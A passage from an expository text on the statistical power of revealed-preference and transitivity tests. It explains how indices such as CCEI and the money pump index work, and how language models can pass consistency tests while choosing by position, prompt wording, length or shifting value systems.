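The parameter λ is the fraction of spending that is random. At λ = 0, the simulated consumer copies the subject, and at λ = 1 it is Becker's consumer. The rest of the procedure follows Bronars, and repeating it for many values of λ gives a power curve for each subject.

Hjertstrand applied this to the subjects in Andreoni and Miller's study who had satisfied GARP, and to 76 subjects in Fisman, Kariv and Markovits's sharing experiment, which used 50 budgets. Most of those 76 violated GARP, so for them he used a version of the test that allows violations as large as the subject's own. The table gives the average power across subjects.

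| Random share of spending (λ) | 8 budgets | 11 budgets | 50 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.1% | 7.1% | 41.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 28.7% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 93.9% | 98.5% |

A consumer who spends half the money at random and otherwise copies a real subject would pass the eleven-budget test more than 60% of the time, so the test is less demanding than it looks from the bottom row alone. With eight budgets, the power for most subjects is practically zero until about 20% of spending is random.

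The results also depend on where the random spending is centred. Uniform shares average out to an equal split between the goods, whatever the subject usually chooses. In a second version, Hjertstrand centres the random shares on the subject's own choices. With fully random spending, this lowers the average power from 74.3% to 37.0% for eight budgets and from 93.9% to 26.6% for eleven.

Much of this drop follows from the formula for the random shares. With two goods, their variance is w(1 − w)/3, which is zero when w is 0 or 1. For a subject who always keeps everything, the "random" consumer also always keeps everything, and so never violates GARP. In the eleven-budget group, power is zero for half of the subjects, even when all spending is supposedly random. The formula is a poor model of irrational behaviour for such people, but the result shows how much the standard figure of 94% depends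 on assuming uniform choice.

Hjertstrand leaves readers to judge what value of λ is reasonable. This is sensible, because a reader who doubts that anyone chooses entirely at random can use the curve to look up the test's power against a milder kind of incoherence.

### How the choice of budgets changes power

Experimenters can raise a test's power by changing the budgets, for example by varying relative prices more. Economists who study national or household data can't choose the budgets, so they sometimes make the test stricter by assuming more about preferences. Alston and Chalfant found that quarterly Australian data on meat consumption satisfied GARP, but 48 quarters of the data failed once they also assumed that spending on each meat rises in proportion to total spending on meat. A failure of the stricter test may reflect a false assumption instead of incoherence.

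When an experiment draws random budgets separately for each subject, the power of each subject's test depends partly on chance. *Correcting for Random Budgets in Revealed Preference Experiments* reanalyses experiments by Choi and colleagues in which each budget line had to cross at least one axis at 50 tokens or more, and neither axis above 100. The usual benchmark for experiments with random budgets is a large group of simulated subjects who choose uniformly at random, each facing a new set of budgets drawn by the same rules. This benchmark therefore measures average power across sets of budgets, not the power of the test a given subject took.

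*Correcting for Random Budgets in Revealed Preference Experiments* instead simulates 500 choosers who pick uniformly at random from each subject's own budgets. In one data set of 1,182 Dutch subjects with 25 budgets each, the simulated choosers' average CCEI ranged from 0.64 on some subjects' budgets to 0.82 on others'. Random choices therefore looked much closer to rational on some sets of budgets. Real subjects also scored higher on those sets, with a CCEI about 0.04 higher when the simulated average was 0.1 higher.

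Adjusting for this luck barely changed the correlations between consistency and characteristics such as age, education and income. Random budgets are therefore less of a problem when comparing large groups than when comparing individuals. Comparing two language models is more like comparing two individuals, so both models should face the same budgets. The paper suggests drawing the budgets once for everyone and filtering out sets of budgets that can't produce violations.

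### A guarantee for smooth choosers

Each benchmark so far describes one kind of incoherent chooser, but *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers a whole class of choosers.

They assume that the researcher draws prices and incomes independently at random and that the chooser always responds to the same budget in the same way. The response must also be smooth, meaning that if prices and income change by a distance d, the chosen bundle can change by at most L × d, where L is a constant the researcher knows.

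The distance between two choosers is the average gap between their bundles over the range of budgets the researcher might draw. A chooser is more than ε from rational if it is more than ε away from every smooth chooser that maximises a utility function. With enough budgets, a GARP test rejects any such chooser with probability at least 1 − δ. For ℓ goods, a sufficient number of budgets is of the order of

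(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

Greater certainty requires relatively few extra budgets, because δ appears only inside a logarithm, but detecting smaller departures from rationality requires many more. With two goods, the main term grows like 1/ε⁵, ignoring logarithms, so halving ε takes about 32 times as many budgets. With four goods, it takes about 128 times as many. The formula shows how the requirement grows, not the actual number of budgets needed.

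The proof relies on smoothness. A smooth chooser makes similar choices from nearby budgets, so enough random observations show roughly how it would choose from any budget. With high probability, every smooth rule that fits the data is then within ε of the chooser's true rule. If the true rule is more than ε from every rational one, no rational rule can fit the data, and the test rejects.

This argument fails for a chooser that is incoherent but within ε of rational, because a rational rule may then fit every observation. The researcher can reduce ε by adding budgets, but no finite number of budgets reduces it to zero. The guarantee also excludes Becker's consumer, who has no fixed response to a budget, and any chooser that switches abruptly when a price changes slightly. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, since L may be hard to determine in practice.

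Their simulations suggest that the number of budgets required can grow much more slowly than the formula implies. They started with rational choices among four goods, added an irrational component of adjustable size, and found the smallest number of budgets that gave 90% power. Halving the irrational component raised this number by about 37% on average. Prices varied more than they usually do in real data, which made violations easier to detect.

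Even so, tests of GARP needed large samples to detect small departures from rationality, while tests of expected utility, a more restrictive theory, needed only modest ones. Experiments often reject expected utility but seldom reject GARP. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that this may be partly because tests of GARP have limited ability to detect small departures.

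## What is lost when small violations are forgiven?

One careless choice out of fifty can be enough to fail GARP, and most people make at least one. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) reports that 83% of subjects violated GARP in an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2007). If every violation counted as proof of incoherence, economists would have to conclude that few people have a utility function. They therefore measure how serious the violations are and often tolerate small ones. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier for an incoherent chooser to pass.

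### The critical cost efficiency index

The most common measure is the CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. The researcher picks a number e between 0 and 1, and counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

e(pₜ · xₜ) ≥ pₜ · xₛ.

With e = 1, this is the ordinary definition. With e = 0.95, a choice reveals a preference only over bundles that were at least 5% cheaper. Lowering e removes revealed preferences and so removes contradictions, until none are left at e = 0. The CCEI is the value of e below which the choices satisfy this weaker version of GARP and above which they violate it.

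Dean and Martin give an example with two consumers, A and B, who complete two tasks. In each task, each consumer has $10 to spend on two goods. In task 1, each good costs $2. In task 2, the first good costs $3 and the second costs $1.

| | Task 1 bundle | Its cost in task 2 | Task 2 bundle | Its cost in task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer A | 1 and 4 units | $7 | 3 units and 1 unit | $8 |
| Consumer B | 2 and 3 units | $9 | 3 units and 1 unit | $8 |

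Both consumers violate GARP, because each could have afforded either bundle in both tasks. B's task 1 choice reveals a preference as long as 10e is at least 8, and B's task 2 choice as long as it is at least 9. When e drops below 0.9, the task 2 choice no longer reveals a preference and the contradiction disappears, so B's CCEI is 0.9. A's contradiction remains until e drops below 0.8, so A's CCEI is 0.8.

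### Other ways to grade violations

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate how much money a trader could extract from the consumer. The trader buys each bundle at the prices where the consumer passed it over, and sells it to the consumer at the prices where the consumer chose it. For two tasks, the trader's profit as a share of the consumer's spending is

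[p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁ · x₁ + p₂ · x₂).

This is the money pump index. It is ($2 + $3)/$20, or 25%, for A and ($2 + $1)/$20, or 15%, for B.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of a chooser's choices that are consistent with one another. It is 50% for both A and B, since removing either choice leaves no contradiction. The index doesn't use prices, so researchers can also apply it to forced choices, but it doesn't measure how serious each violation is.

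The minimum cost index, from Dean and Martin's (2016) *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, accounts for both the number and severity of violations. The researcher deletes revealed preferences until no cycles remain. Each deletion costs the difference in price between the chosen bundle and the rejected one. The index is the lowest total cost that removes all the cycles, divided by total spending. The cheapest deletion costs $2 for A and $1 for B, so their indices are 10% and 5%.

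These indices can differ a lot on longer cycles. In Dean's lecture notes *Testing for Rationality* (2015), a consumer picks x₁ when x₂ is $1 cheaper, x₂ when x₃ is $1 cheaper, and x₃ when x₁ is $10 cheaper. Forgiving a $1 difference is enough to break this cycle, but a trader could extract $12 from it.

### How tolerance reduces power

Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, measured how power changes when researchers accept a CCEI below 1. He used budgets from his own laboratory experiment, an experiment in which psychiatric patients earned and spent tokens, and US national consumption data. For each data set, he ran 1,000 simulations of random choice, much as Bronars had done, and repeated the test at values of e from 1 down to 0.9.

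At e = 0.95, almost 90% of the random data passed. At e = 0.9, more than 97% passed. Passing at e = 0.95 therefore multiplies the odds that a consumer is coherent rather than random by only about 1.1, and passing at e = 0.9 multiplies them by at most 1.03.

Economists had drawn much stronger conclusions from such scores. Varian described the patients' behaviour as "very close to satisfying GARP" because 98% of choices were at least 95% efficient. Cox added data on the same patients' work and savings, found that 37 of 38 passed with a 10% tolerance, and called their choices highly consistent with utility maximisation. Sippel objected that a test with so much tolerance cannot distinguish utility maximisation from random choice.

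For example, suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend in each of two tasks. Meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 1.1 in the first task, and the prices are swapped in the second. A chooser who picks a random point on each budget line violates GARP about 23% of the time. This drops to less than 5% with a 5% tolerance, and to zero with a 10% tolerance. Every bundle on one budget line costs at least 90.9 points at the other task's prices, so no chooser, however incoherent, could get a CCEI below 0.9 on these budgets.

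Larger price differences help in this example, but Sippel found a severe loss of power even in experiments with considerable price variation. In other experiments, random choice scores much lower. Choi and colleagues found in 2007 that most of their randomly generated data sets had a CCEI below 0.9, and random choice averaged well below 0.9 on the Dutch subjects' budgets described earlier. A CCEI of 0.95 would be informative in those experiments but almost uninformative in Sippel's three data sets, so we can't interpret it without knowing how random choice scores on the same budgets.

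Economists nevertheless often use a fixed cut-off of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. There is no consensus on which to use, and Varian admitted that he suggested 0.95 mainly for sentimental reasons (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021, *Are consumers rational?*).

The other indices also need to be compared with random choice. Dean and Martin applied an early version of the minimum cost index to two years of grocery purchases by 977 households in the Denver area. To make a household's choices consistent, they had to delete revealed preferences worth an average of just 0.16% of its spending. But random choices from the same budgets averaged only 0.45%, so Dean and Martin concluded that the households were "only moderately more rational" than random choosers. When they pooled the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one consumer's, the index rose to about 12%, compared with about 8% for pooled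 random choices, so a mixture of different people's preferences can look less coherent than random choice.

### Does a higher CCEI mean more stable preferences?

Even with a random benchmark, the CCEI may not measure how irrational a consumer is. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) questions the common view that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.9 wastes 10% of their income. A consumer wastes money only if they have a goal they could have reached for less. If a model perfectly maximises one utility function in task 1 and a different one in task 2, its CCEI may be well below 1, even though it wasted nothing according to the utility function it used in each task.

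Echenique also shows that a chooser with less stable preferences can have a higher CCEI. In the earlier example, a model had 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes in each of two tasks. Meat cost 1 point and tomatoes cost 2 in task 1, and the prices were swapped in task 2. The model spent 20% of its points on meat in task 1 and 80% in task 2, and had a CCEI of 0.8. Suppose a second model spends nothing on meat in task 1 and 70% in task 2. If each model's tastes at any moment fix the share it spends on meat, the second model's tastes have changed more, by 70 percentage points instead of 60. But its CCEI is higher, at 0.95, because its task 2 bundle of 35 meat and 30 tomatoes would have cost 95 points in task 1.

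The CCEI is higher because a contradiction disappears as soon as its smallest difference is forgiven. The second model's other choice was far more wasteful, since its task 1 bundle would have cost only 50 points in task 2, but this doesn't affect the CCEI. The money pump index adds the two differences together and ranks the models the other way round, at 20% for the first and 27.5% for the second. Dean's notes point out a related weakness: more violations don't lower the CCEI if they are no worse than the worst one already there.

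Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the CCEI. If a consumer's CCEI is 0.9, there is some utility function under which the consumer could never have saved much more than 10% while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved almost 10% in at least one task.

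This gives the CCEI an exact meaning, but the same statement is true of a random chooser that happens to score 0.9. The score measures how closely the best utility function fits the choices, and doesn't imply that the chooser was trying to maximise that function. Polisson and Quah are right that the CCEI is a meaningful measure of fit, but Echenique is still right to object to using it to measure how stable someone's preferences are.

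### Violations with a perfect score

The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. This happens when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. In the 12-point example, x costs 1 and y costs 2 in task 1, and the prices are swapped in task 2. Suppose the chooser buys 2 units of x and 5 of y in task 1, then 4 of each in task 2. The task 2 bundle would also have cost 12 points in task 1, so in task 1 the chooser reveals that it likes the task 1 bundle at least as much as the task 2 bundle. But the task 1 bundle would have cost only 9 points in task 2, so in task 2 the chooser reveals that it strictly prefers the task 2 bundle.

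These choices violate GARP. But if e is even slightly below 1, the task 2 bundle no longer fits within the task 1 budget, and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 1, even though the money pump index is 12.5%. Echenique and colleagues construct a three-task example in which the CCEI is 1 and the money pump index is as close to 100% as they like.

GARP violations with a CCEI of 1 are common in experiments. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, found that they made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. Andrews proves that researchers can avoid the problem by drawing prices independently from continuous distributions. If the chooser always spends the whole budget and responds only to the current task's prices and income, a CCEI of 1 then means, with probability one, that the choices satisfy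 GARP. Researchers can also report both the CCEI and whether GARP holds.

### Making randomness the null hypothesis

Cherchye and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with one that depends on the budgets and on the chooser. Their test, which Seror later used on language models, also reverses the usual null hypothesis by starting from the assumption that the chooser is random. A researcher must reject that hypothesis before claiming that the chooser is approximately rational.

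They define a random consumer as one who picks the proportions of the goods without regard to prices or income, and then buys as much as the budget allows. The proportions can come from any distribution, so the researcher doesn't have to assume uniform choice. If the consumer is random in this sense, it doesn't matter which proportions went with which budget, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference to the CCEI. The procedure is:

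1. Calculate the CCEI of the real choices.
2. Keep the budgets in place and shuffle the chosen proportions among them.
3. Scale each bundle up or down so that it uses the whole budget.
4. Calculate the CCEI of the shuffled choices.
5. Repeat for every possible order or, if there are too many, for a large random sample of orders.
6. Find the share of shuffled data sets whose CCEI is at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

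For example, a bundle of 20 meat and 40 tomatoes has a ratio of 1 to 2, so on a 100-point budget where meat costs 2 points and tomatoes cost 1, it becomes 25 meat and 50 tomatoes.

Cherchye and colleagues illustrate the test with nine choices whose CCEI is 0.984. There are 362,880 ways to order nine choices, and 2.49% of them score at least as high. The test therefore rejects randomness at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, even though 0.984 passes the usual cut-off of 0.95. A set of budgets that can't produce violations won't make a chooser look rational on this test, because every shuffled data set then has a CCEI of 1 and the p-value is 100%.

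Because of this caution, the test can miss rational choosers when there are few tasks. With two goods and eight tasks, it rejected randomness at the 10% level for only 55% of simulated consumers whose choices were at least 99% efficient. With 20 tasks, it did so for all of them.

Cherchye and colleagues then applied the test to real people's choices in Fisman, Kariv and Markovits's sharing experiment, which used 50 budgets. The test rejected randomness at the 1% level for 72% of the 76 subjects who divided money between themselves and one other person, and for 83% of the 65 subjects whose choices involved three people.

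The results for grocery shoppers were much weaker. The data covered 494 American households over two years, with up to 26 four-week periods for each. Their average CCEI was 0.95, but the test rejected random choice for only 10% of them at the 1% level and 40% at the 10% level. If every household had chosen at random, those figures would have been at most about 1% and 10%, so some households were clearly not choosing at random. For most of them, though, a high CCEI was not enough to rule out random choice.

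Echenique and colleagues had tested the same 494 households with the opposite null hypothesis, that the households were rational. They found that 396 violated GARP, but errors in the recorded prices could account for the size of the violations, so they could not reject rationality. For many households, then, the data are too weak to reject either hypothesis.

### What rejecting randomness leaves open

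The test cannot distinguish some coherent consumers from the random consumer it assumes. Someone who always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, whatever the prices, may be maximising a utility function. But because their proportions never vary, shuffling them changes nothing and the p-value is always 100%. Cherchye and colleagues also describe a household in which Ann always buys cereal and milk at 2 to 1, Bob always buys them at 1 to 2, and chance decides who goes shopping. Both people are consistent, but the household counts as a random consumer.

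Conversely, the test can reject randomness for a chooser that has no single stable utility function. Cherchye and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently varied budgets, the test will almost certainly reject randomness for any approximate utility maximiser. Their definition of "approximate" sets no minimum efficiency, so it includes a consumer who sometimes chooses almost perfectly but is otherwise only guaranteed to do as well as a perfect maximiser with half the money.

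Suppose a model flips a coin in each task to decide whether to spend 30% or 70% of its points on meat. Its CCEI can't fall below about 0.92 at any prices, because a utility function whose best choice is always an equal split of spending fits its choices that well. Shuffled proportions score much lower if prices vary widely, since the model buys less meat when meat is expensive. With enough tasks, the test will therefore reject randomness even though the model decides by flipping a coin. Cherchye and colleagues note that a researcher could instead take random spending shares as the null hypothesis. The model fits that hypothesis exactly, so a test that shuffled spending shares would seldom reject the hypothesis.

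## Which kinds of incoherence can a test miss?

Researchers usually calculate a test's power against random choice, but language models tend to be inconsistent in systematic ways. Such a model can pass a test that random choices would almost always fail.

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, for example, Seror (2025) gave 39 models five moral questions and made them choose from restricted sets of answers in 160 rounds. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 data sets of random choices from the same sets. Seven models passed the test by being more consistent than at least 95% of the random data sets, and Seror describes them as acting as if they nearly maximised a utility function. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so most of the seven were probably not choosing at random. But the comparison doesn't show how often models that are incoherent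 in other ways would pass.

Language models resemble at least four such choosers. One chooses options by their position, one has values that change with its assigned role or the wording of the prompt, one ranks options by an irrelevant feature such as length, and one alternates between several value systems.

### Choosing by position

Suppose a model always picks the option listed first. A researcher numbers ten outcomes and asks about each pair once, always listing the lower number first. The model then picks outcome 1 over all the others, outcome 2 over all but outcome 1, and so on. Its 45 choices form a perfect ranking, so it passes the test every time. Random choices would pass about once in ten million attempts.

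If the researcher decides at random which outcome to list first, the model's choices become as random as coin flips, and it will almost certainly fail the test. If the researcher pools the answers from both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, the model counts as indifferent between all the outcomes and passes. Only comparing the answers from the two orders is sure to reveal that the model's choices depend on the order.

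A milder position bias can also go undetected when results from both orders are pooled. Suppose an AI's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, where the difference in scores gives the log odds. A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 2 points. The AI picks A over B 95% of the time when A comes first, but only 27% of the time when B does. Over both orders, it picks A over B 61% of the time, B over C 61% and A over C 74%. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The same holds for any scores and any size of bonus, because the pooled rate always rises with the difference in scores.

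Budget tests have the same weakness. A model might always spend 70% of its points on whichever good is named first. If the researcher always names the goods in the same order, this model passes GARP at any prices, because some utility function makes those fixed shares optimal. If the researcher shuffles the order, the model spends either 30% or 70% of its points on meat at random, like the model described earlier, and its CCEI still can't fall below about 0.92.

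Position bias varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between texts such as film summaries and product descriptions. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, the model changed its choice on 40% of the items when the order of the texts changed.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* shows how a model can appear coherent even when its answers depend on the order of the options. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven principles, and read the probability of each answer from the model. In one set of scenarios, the answers that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast favoured formed a perfect ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation. When the researchers swapped the two scenarios in every question,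 Grok's answers again formed a perfect ranking, but physical harm was now the second least serious violation.

The two rankings disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs, so in each of those pairs Grok favoured whichever option was in the same position both times. Random choices have only a 0.24% chance of forming a perfect ranking of seven options, so a researcher who used either order alone would have had strong evidence that Grok wasn't choosing at random, but no sign that position was affecting its choices. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the violations that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 cases across five models and six levels of severity.

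Changing the labels does not necessarily remove position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a version of the model Qwen chose among several images for each of 300 prompts. When two-character codes replaced the letters A to D, Qwen still picked the first image 52% of the time, while a chooser with no position bias would pick it 28% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models that were allowed to declare a tie. But the texts in each pair were identical, which made a tie the obvious answer. A model that correctly declares a tie in this test may still choose by position when it must pick between two different outcomes.

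### Values that change with the prompt

A model can rank outcomes one way under one prompt and differently under another. If a researcher uses the same prompt throughout, the model passes every consistency test, because all its answers come from one ranking. Adding outcomes, questions or repetitions doesn't reveal the other ranking.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to carry out while it played different personas. They calculated separate utilities for each persona. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so the assistant's preferences were almost no guide to what the evil persona would choose.

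Gilg and colleagues trained a simple statistical probe to predict the assistant's utilities from the model's internal activity. When they applied it to the model's activity in the evil role, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. This suggests that the model represents what it favours in partly the same way in both roles, even though the two roles don't share a common ranking.

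A model that adopts a different role is not always incoherent. An actor who makes cruel choices on stage has not changed their values. But it is a mistake to attribute a utility function measured in one role to the model in general.

Changes are harder to excuse when the role should make little difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models to assess job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They told the models to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and chose these roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter's quality. The role significantly changed the ratings for three of the six cultural dimensions.

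The answer format can matter even more. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

A utility function that ranks the countries can fit the first set of answers, and one that values them all equally can fit the second. The two sets don't strictly contradict each other, since a forced choice may reveal a preference too weak to report. But a consistency test on either set alone would not show that the ranking depends on the format.

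### Ranking by an irrelevant feature

A model that always picks the option with the longer description passes every consistency test as long as the descriptions stay the same. It ranks options by length, so its choices can't form a cycle, and they don't change when the researcher reorders the options or rewords the question. Word count is a utility function that fits every choice, and it would correctly predict choices the researcher had held back.

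Language models respond to such features. Soumik gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often, by 12 points.

Formatting had a larger effect. When the content was the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose by 76 points, while GPT-4o favoured it by 10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four most biased models, so the bias doesn't seem to arise because formatted text is easier to read.

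None of these models judged by length alone. When Soumik had cut the shorter answer off partway, all five models preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. But an irrelevant feature such as length can help make a ranking look coherent even if it decides only the close cases.

To expose a preference for length, a researcher must describe the same outcome in different ways. Suppose a model always picks the option with the longer description. It picks a pay rise described in ten words over a pet parrot described in five, but switches to the parrot if the researcher describes the same parrot in fifteen words. The model has a stable utility function over pieces of text, but not over the outcomes they describe. A researcher who uses only one description for each outcome can't tell whether the model is ranking the outcomes or the descriptions.

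### Alternating between value systems

A model might also have several value systems and use one of them to answer each question. Suppose it follows the ordering A > B > C 60% of the time and another ordering 40% of the time. If the researcher asks each question many times, how often the model picks each option depends on the second ordering.

| Second ordering | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong stochastic transitivity |
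|---|---|---|---|---|
| C > A > B | 100% | 60% | 60% | Violated |
| C > B > A | 60% | 60% | 60% | Satisfied |

In both cases, the model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C in most of its answers, so the majority choices match the first ordering and form no cycle. The same would be true with 500 outcomes, because an ordering that the model follows more than half the time determines the majority choice for every pair, however different its other values are.

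The rates are more informative than the majorities. If the second ordering is C > A > B, the model always picks A over B, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it always to pick A over C, but it does so only 60% of the time. If the second ordering is instead the reverse of the first, all three rates are 60% and the condition holds. A test of strong stochastic transitivity can therefore miss a model whose two value systems rank every pair of options in opposite order.

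Repeating the questions, which normally makes a test more reliable, can hide this kind of incoherence. If the model picks an ordering separately for each question and the researcher asks each question only once, the answers form a cycle 24% of the time in both cases, almost as often as coin flips would. With enough repetitions, the majority choices never form a cycle.

A model with only one ranking, A > B > C, would also produce the 60% rates if it followed that ranking a fifth of the time and chose at random otherwise. No analysis of the rates can distinguish this model from one with two opposite value systems. Asking all three questions in one conversation might distinguish them, if a model with two value systems uses the same one throughout. Its answers would then never form a cycle, whereas the partly random model's answers would form one 24% of the time.

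Not everyone would call alternating between orderings incoherent. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a professor who offers to meet a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings during the week, so she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking of the places on any given day is consistent.

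They propose testing instead whether any mixture of orderings could have produced the choices. If P(x, y) is the rate at which the chooser picks x over y, every mixture must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. At most 10% of the orderings they use can put B above A, and at most 10% can put C above B, so at least 80% must put A above C. If they pick A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of orderings can explain their choices.

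Regenwetter and colleagues applied this approach to 107 sets of choices pooled across participants. Four violated the mixture model significantly at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The approach is a reasonable test of whether people are consistent at any given moment, but it has no power to detect a chooser that alternates between value systems, because every such chooser passes by definition.

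### Evidence for several orderings in language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young's study provides the most direct evidence that language models may alternate in this way. It covered seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each question had four wordings, made up of two phrasings, each with and without a role such as a professional comedian. The options had random letters as labels, so a preference for a particular letter would not consistently favour any item.

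Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices:

1. Rank the items by the average rate at which they win.
2. For every three items, calculate how far the top item's rate against the bottom item falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires.
3. Average these shortfalls, counting zero when there is none.
4. Fit a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows.
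5. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

The curve can take any shape that never falls, so the test does not assume a particular form for the noise, such as a bell curve. It does require the noise to be independent and to have the same distribution for every item.

The study rejected a single noisy ranking in nearly all cases, even with wording and order held fixed, but the size of the violations varied greatly. For the typical combination of wording and order, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many answers, even a tiny departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

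Always listing the options in the same order does not remove position bias. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 2, suppose the researcher always lists B before A and both before C. The model picks B over A 73% of the time and A over C 98% of the time, but B over C only 95% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. The test on the pooled answers is a better safeguard, because averaging the two orders prevents a constant bonus for the first position from causing violations.

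Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five components, each with its own scores for the 50 items. For every answer, the language model picks component k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that component's scores θₖ. The overall probability of picking item i over item j is

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

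where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The fitting procedure favours a small number of components.

The effective number of components, calculated from the weights πₖ, summarises the results. It is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally and 1.96 if two split it 60/40. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
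|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In 19 of the 28 cases, the effective number of components was above 1.5. Human answers to the moral dilemmas, pooled from many people, had an effective number of 2.57. Choices in the largest human component, with 59% of the weight, tended to spare children and pregnant women, while those in another, with 26%, tended to spare doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single component that resembled the largest human one.

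More components always make it easier to fit existing data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. For jokes and city populations, they were small or absent, even though several of those fits had about three or more effective components.

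### Do the components represent value systems?

The results for factual questions suggest caution, because the correct answers don't depend on values. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its dominant component. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". They interpret the components in the moral dilemmas as distinct value systems, but the fitting procedure can't distinguish a second value system from a consistent misunderstanding of certain items.

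Some of the component counts are also uncertain. Four of the 28 fits converged poorly. In simulations with a known answer, the method worked well with up to four components but less well with five, so the counts near the maximum of five may be unreliable (4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B).

Mixtures of orderings probably don't explain all the violations either. In the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had only one component, but its typical excess shortfall was 3.3 percentage points, higher than the 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B, which had almost four components. For half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one component and an excess of 7.7 points.

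Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible causes. One is comparison along several dimensions, as when the ornament buyer prefers each box for a different coloured ball. The other is correlated noise. Suppose A and B are very similar, such as two doctors of slightly different ages, and A's score is slightly higher. If random changes in appeal affect A and B equally, A always beats B, though each might beat C only 60% of the time. A model that alternates between A > B > C and C > A > B can produce the same rates, but here they come from one set of scores. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

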